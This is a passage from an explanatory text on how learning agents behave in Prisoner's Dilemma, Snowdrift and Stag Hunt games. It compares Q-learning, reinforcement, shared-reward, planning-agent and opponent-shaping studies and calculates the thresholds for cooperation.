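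The point where both learners cooperate half the time is still an equilibrium, but it is now a saddle point, which attracts them in one direction and repels them in another. Near it, the average of their two probabilities of cooperating returns to 50%, while any gap between the probabilities grows. The learners can remain there only if their probabilities stay exactly equal, which rarely happens when they learn independently, because their random actions give them different experiences.

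The mixed equilibrium in Stag Hunt is also a saddle point, but there the two learners' probabilities of cooperating move closer together while their average moves away from 50%. With the example payoffs, both learners end up cooperating if their starting probabilities add up to more than 1, and defecting if the total is less than 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two learners stop cooperating, just as a population does.

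When an agent instead trains in self-play with shared parameters, both players use the same policy, so x and y are always equal. The two equations reduce to the population equation, and the agent can settle near 50% cooperation in Snowdrift. This is the same cooperation rate as for two separate learners, but welfare is 1.4 a round instead of 1.8. A mechanism that only helped the two copies tell themselves apart could therefore raise welfare by 0.4 a round without changing the cooperation rate.

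With shared parameters, the result also depends on which payoff the training code uses. If the code adjusts each copy's policy using only that copy's payoff, it treats the other copy as fixed, and the agent moves towards 50% cooperation. If it uses the sum of both payoffs, the agent moves towards full cooperation, because two copies with the same cooperation probability earn most when that probability is 1. The baseline then includes shared reward, which is itself a cooperation mechanism.

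Poland and Hutter found similar patterns with more elaborate agents. Besides their planning agent, they tested a slower learner that chooses among 16 rules. Each rule gives a move for every possible outcome of the previous round, and the learner comes to favour the rules that have earned most. When two of these slower learners played each other, they usually ended in mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but learned to cooperate in almost half of the Stag Hunt runs. That fraction is rough because each pairing had only ten runs.

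In Chicken, the planner usually defected in most or all rounds while the slow learner cooperated. Poland and Hutter call a player that does this the "dominant defector". The slow learner played almost at random at first, so the planner quickly learned to defect, and the slow learner then did best by cooperating. Two identical planners made the same move in every round and failed to learn properly in any of the three games. When Poland and Hutter let one of the planners look one round further ahead in Chicken, it became the dominant defector.

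How long partners stay together can matter as much as how many agents there are. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) studies agents that play repeated games and adjust in small steps to improve their own payoff. Learning through brief encounters in a population could reverse the direction of change seen in stable pairs. When agents could also partly choose their partners, selfish learning in large populations could reach the best possible payoffs. A baseline measured in fixed pairs may therefore be wrong for a mechanism tested in a population.

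### Noisy learners and what to record

Real learners don't always move towards the better action. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, apply one noisy learning rule to all three games. At each step, one of two players compares its current payoff with what the other action would have earned against the same move by its partner. It switches with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × gain)),

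where the gain is the difference between the two payoffs and β measures how sensitive the player is to it. A player with β = 0 decides by a coin toss. A player with a very high β switches only when that pays.

For two players with the same β, Couto and colleagues derive how often each outcome occurs in the long run. In terms of greed and fear, mutual cooperation has a weight of e^(−β × Greed), mutual defection has a weight of e^(β × Fear), and each of the two outcomes with one cooperator has a weight of 1. Dividing each weight by the total gives its frequency. At β = 5, the formula gives these results for the example payoffs:

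| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect | Cooperation rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1% | 21% | 78% | 12% | 0.12 |
| Snowdrift | 6% | 88% | 6% | 50% | 0.85 |
| Stag Hunt | 44% | 12% | 44% | 50% | 0.45 |

The cooperation rate is 50% in both Snowdrift and Stag Hunt, although the players almost always choose different actions in Snowdrift and the same action in Stag Hunt. The rate stays at 50% for every value of β, including zero, so it can't be used to tell whether the agents have learned. Researchers should therefore record how often each of the four outcomes occurs in each run.

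As β rises, the outcomes approach mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single cooperator in Snowdrift and the risk-dominant equilibrium in Stag Hunt. In the example Stag Hunt, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, so runs spend equal time in each. Lowering S from −0.4 to −0.6 makes mutual defection 2.7 times as common as mutual cooperation at β = 5, and 55 times as common at β = 20. A small change in payoffs can therefore change the baseline greatly when learners are sensitive.

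Couto and colleagues also pair players with different sensitivities. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the more sensitive player defects more often and earns more. In a Snowdrift game with T = 1.5 and S = 0.1, the less sensitive player earns more. When it is the only cooperator, it gets just 0.1 and loses little by defecting, so it still switches to defection 45% of the time. Both players are then defecting, and the more sensitive one quickly switches to cooperating. The less sensitive player now gets 1.5 and has more to lose by switching again.

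Couto and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Poland and Hutter's, where the erratic learner usually ended up as the cooperator. This is probably because Poland and Hutter's slow learner explored less over time, so its partner's early lead could last, whereas Couto and colleagues' players never stop making noisy choices. In both studies, differences between the agents affect who free rides in Snowdrift, so researchers should report each agent's payoff separately when their settings differ.

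### A Q-learning update and the effect of memory

The simplest Q-learning agents keep their estimates in a table instead of a neural network. The entry Q(s, a) is the estimated long-run reward from taking action a in state s, where the state is whatever the agent observes. After each round, the agent updates the entry for the action it took:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [payoff + γ × best Q in the next state]

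The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ is the discount factor.

An agent with no memory of past moves is always in the same state, so the future term in its estimates is the same for both actions, and only the immediate payoffs can make the estimates differ. In the example Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting yields 0.4 more than cooperating against any given partner, so the agent should eventually learn to defect. This may take a while because the agent updates only the estimate for the action it took, and the other estimate can become outdated as the partner changes. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) studies two memoryless learners in the 5-3-1-0 Prisoner's Dilemma and describes transient cooperation, oscillations and long-lasting but impermanent states. A researcher who stopped training too early could mistake any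 of these for the final result.

Suppose instead that the agent remembers both players' last moves, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Both players have just cooperated, and in that state the agent's estimate is 5 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. It explores by defecting, its partner cooperates, and it receives 1.4. The new state is "I defected and my partner cooperated", where its best estimate is 3. The updated estimate for defecting is

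0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (1.4 + 0.9 × 3) = 4.01.

Cooperating would have given the agent a reward of 1 and kept it in a state worth 5, raising its estimate for cooperating from 5 to 5.05. Defecting gave it 0.4 more in that round but led to a state worth 2 less. An agent with memory can therefore learn that defection reduces its later rewards, but only if its partner has learned to respond to defection.

Two Q-learners can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma without any added mechanism. In the game Zheng and colleagues describe, greed and fear were both 0.2 and agents explored 1% of the time. Cooperation was high when agents gave weight to past experience (a low learning rate, α) and to future rewards (a high discount factor, γ). Some cooperation survived among short-sighted agents that retained their experience, while other settings led to defection. The cooperating agents used win-stay,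 lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good outcome and changes it after a bad one. Two players that use this strategy both return to cooperation after a round of mutual defection.

The baseline cooperation rate for Q-learning in the Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore be near 100% or near zero, depending on α and γ. When a paper reports that a mechanism raised cooperation from zero, the baseline may have been zero because the chosen α and γ made cooperation unlikely. Varying α and γ both with and without the mechanism would be more convincing.

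In *Learning with repeated-game strategies*, Ioannou and Romero (2014) studied all three games with learners that choose whole strategies instead of single moves. The learners used experience-weighted attraction, a rule that scores each strategy by what it has earned and, to some extent, by what it would have earned. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they most often reached Grim Trigger, the "Trigger" strategy in Skyrms's example. In Stag Hunt and Chicken, the most common strategies were win-stay, lose-shift and Grim Trigger. Pairs that settled quickly reached cooperative outcomes, but extremely slow pairs did not.

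Other versions of experience-weighted attraction reduce to reinforcement learning, best responses or the replicator equation. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (2017) shows that, with some parameters, experience-weighted attraction can settle on mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In games with two equilibria like those of Stag Hunt, it may reach only the better one. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* finds that optimistic learners, which give more weight to better-than-expected results, coordinate better in Stag Hunt. None of these agents tries to raise its partner's payoff, so a self-interested baseline can be cooperative.

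The number of partners also changes the baseline. In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), cooperation among Q-learners on a grid never fell to zero, even when the temptation to defect was high. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026) finds that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is highest when agents have about three or four neighbours, on regular grids and on networks where a few agents have many links. A mechanism tested on a network therefore needs to be compared with a baseline from the same network.

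Whether self-interest is the right baseline can depend on how long agents learn. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* compares selfish learning with a rule that also gives weight to fairness, in a repeated game where helping costs 1 and gives the partner 2. Selfish learning wins when agents have only a few learning steps. After about 60 steps, a small group using the fairer rule can drive selfish learning out of the population. Selfish learners are still a useful comparison, but a competitive process may not produce them.

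### One reinforcement rule in all three games

In 2002 Michael Macy and Andreas Flache applied a single reinforcement rule to the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) replicated the model and explained its long-run behaviour. Agents in this model are simpler than Q-learners. Each has a probability of cooperating and an aspiration level, the payoff that separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones. The agents don't remember past moves, plan ahead or know what their partners earned.

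After each round, the agent subtracts its aspiration level from its payoff and divides by the largest such difference possible in the game, ignoring signs. This gives a stimulus s between −1 and 1. If p is the probability of the action just taken and l is the learning rate, then

- p becomes p + l × s × (1 − p) if s is positive;
- p becomes p + l × s × p if s is negative.

Suppose two agents play the example Prisoner's Dilemma with an aspiration level of 0.7 and a learning rate of 0.5, and each starts by cooperating half the time. If both defect, each gets 0, which is below its aspiration level, and its probability of cooperating rises to 66%. If both cooperate, each gets 1 and the probability rises to 57%. If only one cooperates, the cooperator's probability falls to 25% because its payoff was below its aspiration level, and the defector's falls to 34% because its payoff was above it. These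 probabilities rise and fall until the agents happen to cooperate several times in a row. Each round of mutual cooperation makes another more likely, so the agents can lock into cooperating.

Lock-in depends on the aspiration level. Izquierdo and colleagues show that the agents are certain to converge to mutual cooperation in all three games if the level is below R but above the larger of S and P, which is the highest payoff a player can guarantee itself. Mutual cooperation is then the only outcome that satisfies both players. With the example payoffs, the range is 0 to 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, and 0.4 to 1 in Snowdrift, so a level of 0.7 is within the range for all three. At 0.2, a lone cooperator in Snowdrift would be satisfied with its payoff of 0.4, so the pair could also lock into an outcome where one player always cooperates and the other free rides. If the level is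 above 1, mutual cooperation doesn't satisfy either player.

If the aspiration level is below every payoff, both actions are reinforced, but the more rewarding one is reinforced more strongly. The average change in the probability of cooperating, p, is then proportional to p(1 − p) times the advantage of cooperating, as in the replicator equation. Changing the aspiration level alone can therefore move a self-interested agent from the replicator baseline to cooperation in all three games.

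Learners can take a very long time to reach cooperation. Izquierdo and colleagues ran the 4-3-1-0 Prisoner's Dilemma 1,000 times for each learning rate, with an aspiration level of 2. At a learning rate of 0.5, almost every pair was close to certain cooperation after 512 rounds. At 1/16, the agents were still cooperating only about 37% of the time after more than two million rounds. Stopping both runs at 10,000 rounds would give very different baselines for the same rule, although both pairs would eventually cooperate.

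Occasional mistakes also undermine cooperation, since one accidental defection can push both agents out of it, and slower learners take longer to return. If the aspiration level is low enough that mutual defection is satisfactory too, mistakes favour defection. In one such Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that started at 90% cooperation ended in mutual cooperation about 70% of the time without mistakes. With rare mistakes, simulated agents drifted towards mutual defection in the long run. An accidental act of cooperation didn't reverse this drift and only reinforced defection. Most reinforcement learners explore at random during training, which has a similar effect to making mistakes, so lock-in may be hard to reproduce with them.

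If the aspiration level adapts to recent payoffs, it rises towards R after a long period of mutual cooperation, and cooperation is no longer reinforced. Long mutual defection lowers it towards P, so defection no longer counts as a failure.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Every learner so far could cooperate by choosing an action labelled "cooperate", but Leibo and colleagues studied agents that also had to learn how to carry out the choice. In Gathering, players collect apples, which earn 1 each and grow back after a delay. Hitting the other player with a beam earns nothing directly but removes that player for a time. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often when apples were scarce or a hit removed the other player for longer.

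In Wolfpack, the study's second game, two wolves chase a moving prey that either can catch alone. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The researchers measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture. This average rose when they increased the reward for hunting together or the distance within which a wolf counted as present. Some pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

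The researchers calculated a payoff matrix for each version of Gathering and Wolfpack, taking cooperators from settings that encouraged cooperation and defectors from settings that discouraged it. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas, while Wolfpack produced examples of all three games. Since both environments could produce a Prisoner's Dilemma, one would expect agents to behave similarly in both, based on the matrices alone.

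A larger neural network made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to a difference in which behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring the other player, but needs skill to aim at a moving rival. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy and hunting together requires coordination. On this account, greater capacity helped agents learn the harder behaviour, which was defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. The explanation is plausible, but they compared only two network sizes, and the default network had only two hidden layers of 32 units.

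Giving more weight to future rewards increased defection in both environments, whereas it supported cooperation among the Q-learners that Zheng and colleagues describe. In a repeated matrix game, an agent gains from defecting immediately and faces any retaliation later. Firing the beam in Gathering earns nothing at first, but the agent benefits later, when it has the apples to itself. A patient agent may therefore defect more or less than an impatient one, depending on when defection is rewarded.

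Given these results, a low baseline in a complex environment could mean either that the agents have a reason to defect or that they are unable to cooperate. In Wolfpack, a researcher could test this by training the same network with a very large reward for hunting together. If the wolves still hunted alone, a mechanism that changed their incentives would probably fail too, and the researcher would need a larger network or longer training before testing it.

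## Testing reciprocity and shared reward in all three games

Once researchers know how often agents cooperate unaided, they can add a mechanism. Two common mechanisms are reciprocity, where players meet repeatedly and respond to each other's past moves, and shared reward, where each agent's reward includes part of its partner's payoff. Researchers can use the example payoffs to calculate how strong each mechanism must be in each game. A mechanism tested at only one strength may succeed in one game and fail in another just because the thresholds differ.

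### How much patience reciprocity needs

Suppose two players cooperate in every round and earn R each time. If one of them defects, it earns T in that round and then a lower payoff, v, in every later round while its partner punishes it. With a discount factor of γ, defecting is worth (1 − γ)T + γv per round on average, compared with R for continuing to cooperate. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

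γ ≥ (T − R) / (T − v).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the harshest punishment is to defect forever, which makes v equal to P, or 0. The threshold is then 0.4 / 1.4, or about 0.29, as in Ito and Tanimoto's formula. The threat is credible, meaning that the punisher has no reason to back down, because a player can do no better than defect against someone who will defect forever.

The same punishment is not a credible threat in Snowdrift, so the threshold of 0.29 that it seems to give there is misleading. When both players defect, each gets 0, but either could get 0.4 by switching to cooperation. The punisher gives up 0.4 a round by continuing to punish, so a defector can expect it to give in. Even a punisher that never gave in couldn't keep the defector's payoff at 0, because the defector could earn 0.4 by cooperating.

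In Snowdrift, a player can credibly punish a defector by switching to the equilibrium in which the defector cooperates alone. The defector then earns 0.4 a round and the punisher earns 1.4, and neither gains by changing its action. With v = 0.4, the threshold is 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.40. No punishment can lower it further, since a player can always get at least 0.4 by cooperating. Switching to the mixed equilibrium instead is a milder punishment, because each player expects to earn 0.70 a round, and it raises the threshold to 0.57.

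In Snowdrift, punishing raises the punisher's payoff from 1 to 1.4. But if players sometimes misread each other's moves, two players may each believe that the other defected first. Each will then punish the other by waiting for them to start shovelling, and both will get 0.

In Stag Hunt, defecting against a cooperator loses 0.4, so the threshold for γ is 0. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) point out that responding to past moves can't create a better equilibrium here, because joint hunting is already an equilibrium in a single round. Repetition can still make cooperation less risky. If players choose between Trigger and Always Defect, as in Skyrms's example, then with γ = 0 Trigger is the better choice only if the partner is at least 50% likely to use it too. This falls to 22% with γ = 0.5 and 4% with γ =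 0.9. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the figures for γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 are 40% and 4%. Trigger becomes risk dominant there only when γ is above 0.44, so between 0.29 and 0.44 cooperation is an equilibrium, but a risky one.

Permanent punishment works poorly for learning agents because they explore at random and would soon trigger it by accident. Shorter punishments sustain cooperation only if the agents are more patient. If the players return to cooperation after one round of punishment, the patience threshold becomes (T − R) / (R − v), which is 0.40 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.67 in Snowdrift. The Prisoner's Dilemma figure applies to win-stay, lose-shift, the strategy that Zheng and colleagues' cooperating Q-learners used.

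A known last round has different effects in the three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Researchers who want to test reciprocity in this game should therefore hide its length from the agents. In Stag Hunt, players can cooperate to the end. In Snowdrift, three rounds are enough to support some cooperation among patient players. They both cooperate in the first round, then one shovels alone in the second and the other in the third, for a total of 2.8 each. A player who defects in the first round must shovel alone in both later rounds, for a total of 2.2.

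Agents that pass a patience threshold may still fail to cooperate. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, note that repeating a game adds cooperative equilibria without removing the bad ones. Players can still defect forever in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, and one player can still free ride on the other forever in Snowdrift.

### Adding the partner's payoff to an agent's own

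For shared reward, let each agent receive its own payoff plus w times its partner's. (Here w is this weight, and no longer the chance of another round.) The two reasons to defect become

- Greed: (T − R) − w(R − S)
- Fear: (P − S) − w(T − P)

A player's cooperation benefits a partner who cooperates by R − S, which appears in the first line, and a partner who defects by T − P, which appears in the second. Shared reward credits the player with part of that benefit, so it has little effect where the benefit is small.

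In the example Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating adds 1.4 to the partner's reward whatever the partner does. Greed and fear therefore both equal 0.4 − 1.4w, and cooperation becomes dominant when w exceeds 0.29. In Snowdrift, helping a partner who is already shovelling adds only 0.6 to that partner's reward, so greed is 0.4 − 0.6w and disappears only at w = 0.67. In Stag Hunt, fear has this same formula and threshold, because hunting stag alongside a hare hunter adds only 0.6 to the hare hunter's reward.

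| Threshold or result | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ at which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, permanent punishment | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The same, one round of punishment | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0 |
| w at which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0 |
| w above which cooperation is dominant | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Result at w = 0.5 | Cooperation is dominant | A population settles near 92% | The tipping point falls to about 8% |

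Patience thresholds for reciprocity show when mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, while thresholds for shared reward usually show when cooperation becomes dominant. This difference is why Stag Hunt seems to be the easiest game for reciprocity and one of the two hardest for shared reward. By the equilibrium test, Stag Hunt needs neither mechanism, because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. The dominance test is stricter, and more useful for agents that start out defecting.

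The result for Snowdrift at w = 0.5 also depends on how the agents are trained, so two laboratories could test the same mechanism at the same strength and reach opposite conclusions about whether it works. In a large population, or in self-play with shared parameters, cooperation rises from 50% to about 92% and average payoffs rise from 0.70 to 0.98. Two separate learners still end up with one cooperating and the other defecting, because greed remains positive at 0.1. Their cooperation rate stays at 50% until w reaches 0.67.

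The Prisoner's Dilemma does not always need the least sharing. In the 5-3-1-0 version, fear disappears at w = 0.25 but greed only at 0.67. Between these weights, the agents are playing Snowdrift, so cooperation in a population rises gradually instead of jumping from 0% to 100%. Cooperation jumps in the example version only because its greed and fear are equal.

### Contracts to share rewards

A designer can build shared reward into an agent, but independent agents could also agree to transfer part of what they earn to each other. Willis and colleagues calculate the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep if cooperation is to be dominant, which they call the symmetrical self-interest level. A player who keeps a share s of its own reward and receives 1 − s of its partner's has the same incentives as one who adds its partner's reward to its own with weight w = (1 − s) / s.

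In their matrices, players can keep up to 3/4 of their rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2/3 in Chicken and Stag Hunt. At exactly these shares, players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting in at least one case, so they must transfer slightly more to have a strict reason to cooperate. With the example payoffs, the limits are 78% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 60% in Snowdrift and Stag Hunt. Players can again keep the most in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they must share somewhat more in the other two games than under the first set of matrices.

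With more than two players, choosing who shares with whom can let players keep more of their rewards. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player's cooperation benefits only one other player. If everyone shares equally with both others, they can keep 60% of their rewards. If each shares only with the player whose cooperation benefits them, they can keep 75%.

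These calculations need a payoff matrix, which more complex environments don't have. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) estimates the threshold by experiment. Independent agents first train on their own rewards, then exchange a gradually increasing share of those rewards until their selfish policies become collective ones.

Exploration could bias such an estimate in Stag Hunt. Two agents that always defect should switch only at w = 0.67, when cooperation becomes dominant. But if exploration makes each agent cooperate 10% of the time, they pass the tipping point once w exceeds about 0.47. The measured threshold would then depend partly on the exploration rate. Repeating the experiment at several exploration rates would show how large the effect is.

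### When one agent shares and the other doesn't

A designer may control only one of the agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) studied this case in Stag Hunt. Their learners are simple by today's standards, but the paper is still useful because its main result follows from the payoffs. They call an agent "prosocial" if it gives weight to its partner's payoff, and the prosocial agents in their experiments weighted both payoffs equally (w = 1). They proved that making either player more prosocial enlarges the set of starting points from which both end up hunting stag. In two-player matrix games, one prosocial agent worked almost as well as two.

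One-sided sharing works in Stag Hunt because the selfish partner also prefers mutual cooperation. Once the prosocial agent hunts stag reliably, the partner's best response is to join it. In the other two games, the partner's best response to a reliable cooperator is to defect. With the example payoffs, an agent with w = 1 would end up with −0.4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.4 in Snowdrift, while its selfish partner would get 1.4 in both. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in dilemmas other than Stag Hunt, and that even in Stag Hunt the agent does better to be selfish if its partner adapts too slowly.

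Some Stag Hunts also remain risky even when both players share fully. In the matrix that Peysakhovich and Lerer used, joint hunters get 2 each and a forager gets 1 whatever the other player does. A lone hunter therefore doesn't benefit the forager, so T − P is 0 and no amount of sharing reduces fear. Sharing still makes a player lose more by abandoning a hunter. With these payoffs, w = 1 halves a player's tipping point, for instance from 67% to 33% when a lone hunter gets −1. This helps explain why prosocial agents hunted together more often, but not always. Willis and colleagues exclude such games from their definition of a social dilemma, because cooperating alone lowers total welfare.

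The same problem is worse in the "weak-link" game, where five players each choose an effort level and the lowest one determines how well the project does. Extra effort by one player benefits nobody unless that player's effort was the lowest. The group coordinated poorly even when all five agents were prosocial and the project was very valuable.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained agents on grid games where the agents had to learn how to hunt. In one game, Harvest, a young plant gives a point to whoever picks it, while a mature plant gives two points to both players. Making one agent prosocial helped, because when one agent waited for the plants to mature, the other easily learned to wait too.

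Making one agent prosocial helped little in a grid version of Stag Hunt, where a stag chases the nearest agent and injures anyone who steps on it alone. Early in training, the chased agent usually met the stag by accident while its partner was elsewhere, so even a prosocial agent learned to stay away. Two prosocial agents did better because each also had a reason to save the other from injury. When the stag ran away instead, the agents never learned to hunt it, because random movement rarely brought them both to it at the same time.

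### Paying learners to cooperate

A third party can also supply the incentives. Tobias Baumann's 2022 thesis, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, tests a "planning agent" that watches two learners and adds rewards or punishments to their payoffs. The experiment is older and its learners are very simple, each with a single parameter that sets its probability of cooperating. It is still unusually informative because it tests the learners in all three games without the planning agent, with it, and after it is switched off.

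The planning agent tries to maximise the players' total payoff. Its incentives affect the total only by changing what the learners do next, so it predicts each learner's next update and adjusts the incentives to make that update raise the total. Each learner started with a 25% probability of cooperating. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten runs, after each phase of 4,000 episodes.

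| Game | No planning agent | Planning agent on | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The three games give similar results while the planning agent is on but differ once it is off, as expected from their equilibria. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in Stag Hunt, so only in that game can the incentives be removed permanently while cooperation continues. Baseline cooperation in Stag Hunt is near zero because both learners started with a 25% probability of cooperating, below the 50% tipping point for this payoff matrix.

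The 53.8% in Chicken is harder to interpret. The standard deviation between runs was 29 percentage points. Since mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium in Chicken, the learners may still have been moving away from it after 4,000 episodes. A longer final phase would show whether they were.

Chicken's low baseline rate of mutual cooperation, only 3.7%, also makes the planning agent look more useful than it was. Total welfare was already 5.44 out of a possible 6, because one player usually cooperated while the other defected. The planning agent raised welfare by about 0.55 in Chicken, compared with almost 4 in each of the other games.

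Baumann also tried a version that could only redistribute rewards between the players. Mutual cooperation was 98.9% in Chicken, 91.4% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 69.2% in Stag Hunt. The Stag Hunt runs had a standard deviation of 45 points, so some must have failed almost completely. Baumann suggests that the best way to promote stag hunting is to make mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less so, which redistribution can't do.

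The planning agent's learning signal may also have mattered. In this Stag Hunt, a cooperator and a defector together earn 2, the same as two defectors. When both learners mostly defect, making one slightly more cooperative therefore hardly changes total welfare, which gives the planning agent almost no signal. If one of two defectors switches to cooperating, the total rises from 2 to 4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 2 to 5.5 in Chicken.

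The planning agent needs access to the learners' parameters, or at least a model of them. *IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) removes this requirement. It uses recorded play to estimate which actions would serve the group and which would serve each agent, then adjusts the incentives until the same actions serve both. In all three iterated games, it changed the payoffs until R exceeded T and S exceeded P, which makes each game a Harmony game.

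This part of the study is also an older result now. It was only an illustration, and Guresti and colleagues report no cooperation rates for it. The test was fairly easy, because the system could give a reward of up to 2 for cooperating, and slightly more than 1 removes every reason to defect in each of their matrices. They didn't switch the incentives off in the matrix games, so the study can't show whether cooperation would have lasted in Stag Hunt and collapsed in the other two.

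### Steering a partner's learning

A reciprocating player responds to its partner's past moves. Opponent shaping goes further, with an agent choosing its behaviour to influence how its partner's policy will change through learning. Researchers have studied it since at least 2018, and recent studies test it on several games at once. A shaper usually tries to maximise its own payoff, so the result should depend on which outcome gives it the most. That outcome is defecting against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift, and mutual cooperation in Stag Hunt.

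Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, found this pattern with two copies of a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it, trained by reinforcement learning on 20-round games. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated its policy after every game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, so it could learn how its play affected the ordinary learner's updates. The table shows average payoffs per round after training.

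| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper got its partner to cooperate almost always while it almost always defected. The pair's cooperation rate rose from near zero to roughly 50%, which would look like progress if a paper reported only that rate. In Chicken, the pair's total payoff hardly changed. Two ordinary learners already settled into one player swerving and the other going straight, and the shaper only ensured that it was the one going straight. Both players benefited only in Stag Hunt.

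In a control experiment, one ordinary learner received the summary of past play that shapers also see, but this alone did not produce the effect. The study used only one small model, and each agent could reply with just a single token, so the results can't show how larger models that talk to each other would behave.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also looked for a way to make shaping cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They note that if the shaper receives the sum of both payoffs, it cooperates and its partner defects in equilibrium, which is the same problem as with one-sided sharing. They instead raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to about 6 and left all other payoffs unchanged. Every run then ended in mutual cooperation. The bonus probably works better because the shaper's best response to a defector is still to defect, so it can make its cooperation conditional.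 With the summed payoff, cooperation is dominant for the shaper, so it has no reason to punish a defector.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a learning rule called DUOS, which updates an agent's policy after each 20-round match. The rule uses the agent's own payoff matrix and the moves and rewards the agent has seen, but not its partner's policy or payoffs. In the 5-3-1-0 Prisoner's Dilemma, a DUOS agent exploited a simple learner that treats its partner as fixed. After 50 matches, the simple learner cooperated about 93% of the time and the DUOS agent about 16%. When the researchers reran the matches with the DUOS agent fixed at its final policy from the first match, the simple learner cooperated only 14% of the time, so its cooperation depended on how the DUOS agent's policy changed over time, not only on the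 final policy. Two DUOS agents playing each other reached 99.8% mutual cooperation.

Lee and colleagues then entered DUOS in tournaments against other methods. For Chicken and Stag Hunt, they kept the rule trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Among the other methods, M-FOS and SHAPER are shapers trained in advance, while LOLA-OM and POLA-OM* predict the partner's next update. Reciprocator rewards itself according to the effects on its partner's returns, and the naive learner does no shaping. Each score is a method's average payoff against the others, scaled so that the best entrant in a game gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The Prisoner's Dilemma tournament also included two methods that don't appear below.

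| Method | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| LOLA-OM | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| POLA-OM* | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The seven methods ranked in exactly opposite orders in Chicken and Stag Hunt. A plausible explanation is that some methods push harder for the outcome that gives them the highest reward. In Stag Hunt that outcome is mutual cooperation, so pushing for it helps both players. In Chicken a player does best by going straight while the other swerves, so two players who both push for this crash. Lee and colleagues report that SHAPER and M-FOS went straight in Chicken and that DUOS did not yield to them, so these pairs mostly crashed. The credible punishment in Snowdrift has the same weakness,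 since it works only if one player eventually cooperates while the other defects.

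## Testing assortment and network structure in all three games

Researchers can also raise cooperation by changing who meets whom. Assortment is the tendency of cooperators to meet each other more often than they would by chance. If a researcher sets its strength directly, the example payoffs give the same threshold in all three games. Networks, in which agents play only with their neighbours, can produce assortment, but their effect depends on the game and on how the agents learn. Some networks lower cooperation in Snowdrift.

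### One threshold for all three games

Suppose each agent either always cooperates or always defects. With probability r, it meets a partner of its own type for certain. Otherwise it meets a random member of the population, in which a share x cooperates. The average payoffs are

- Cooperator: rR + (1 − r)[xR + (1 − x)S]
- Defector: rP + (1 − r)[xT + (1 − x)P]

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of cooperating:

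r(R − P) − (1 − r)[x × Greed + (1 − x) × Fear]

The expression in square brackets is the usual gain from defecting. It is an average of greed and fear, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, M. Cooperators therefore earn more at every population mix if
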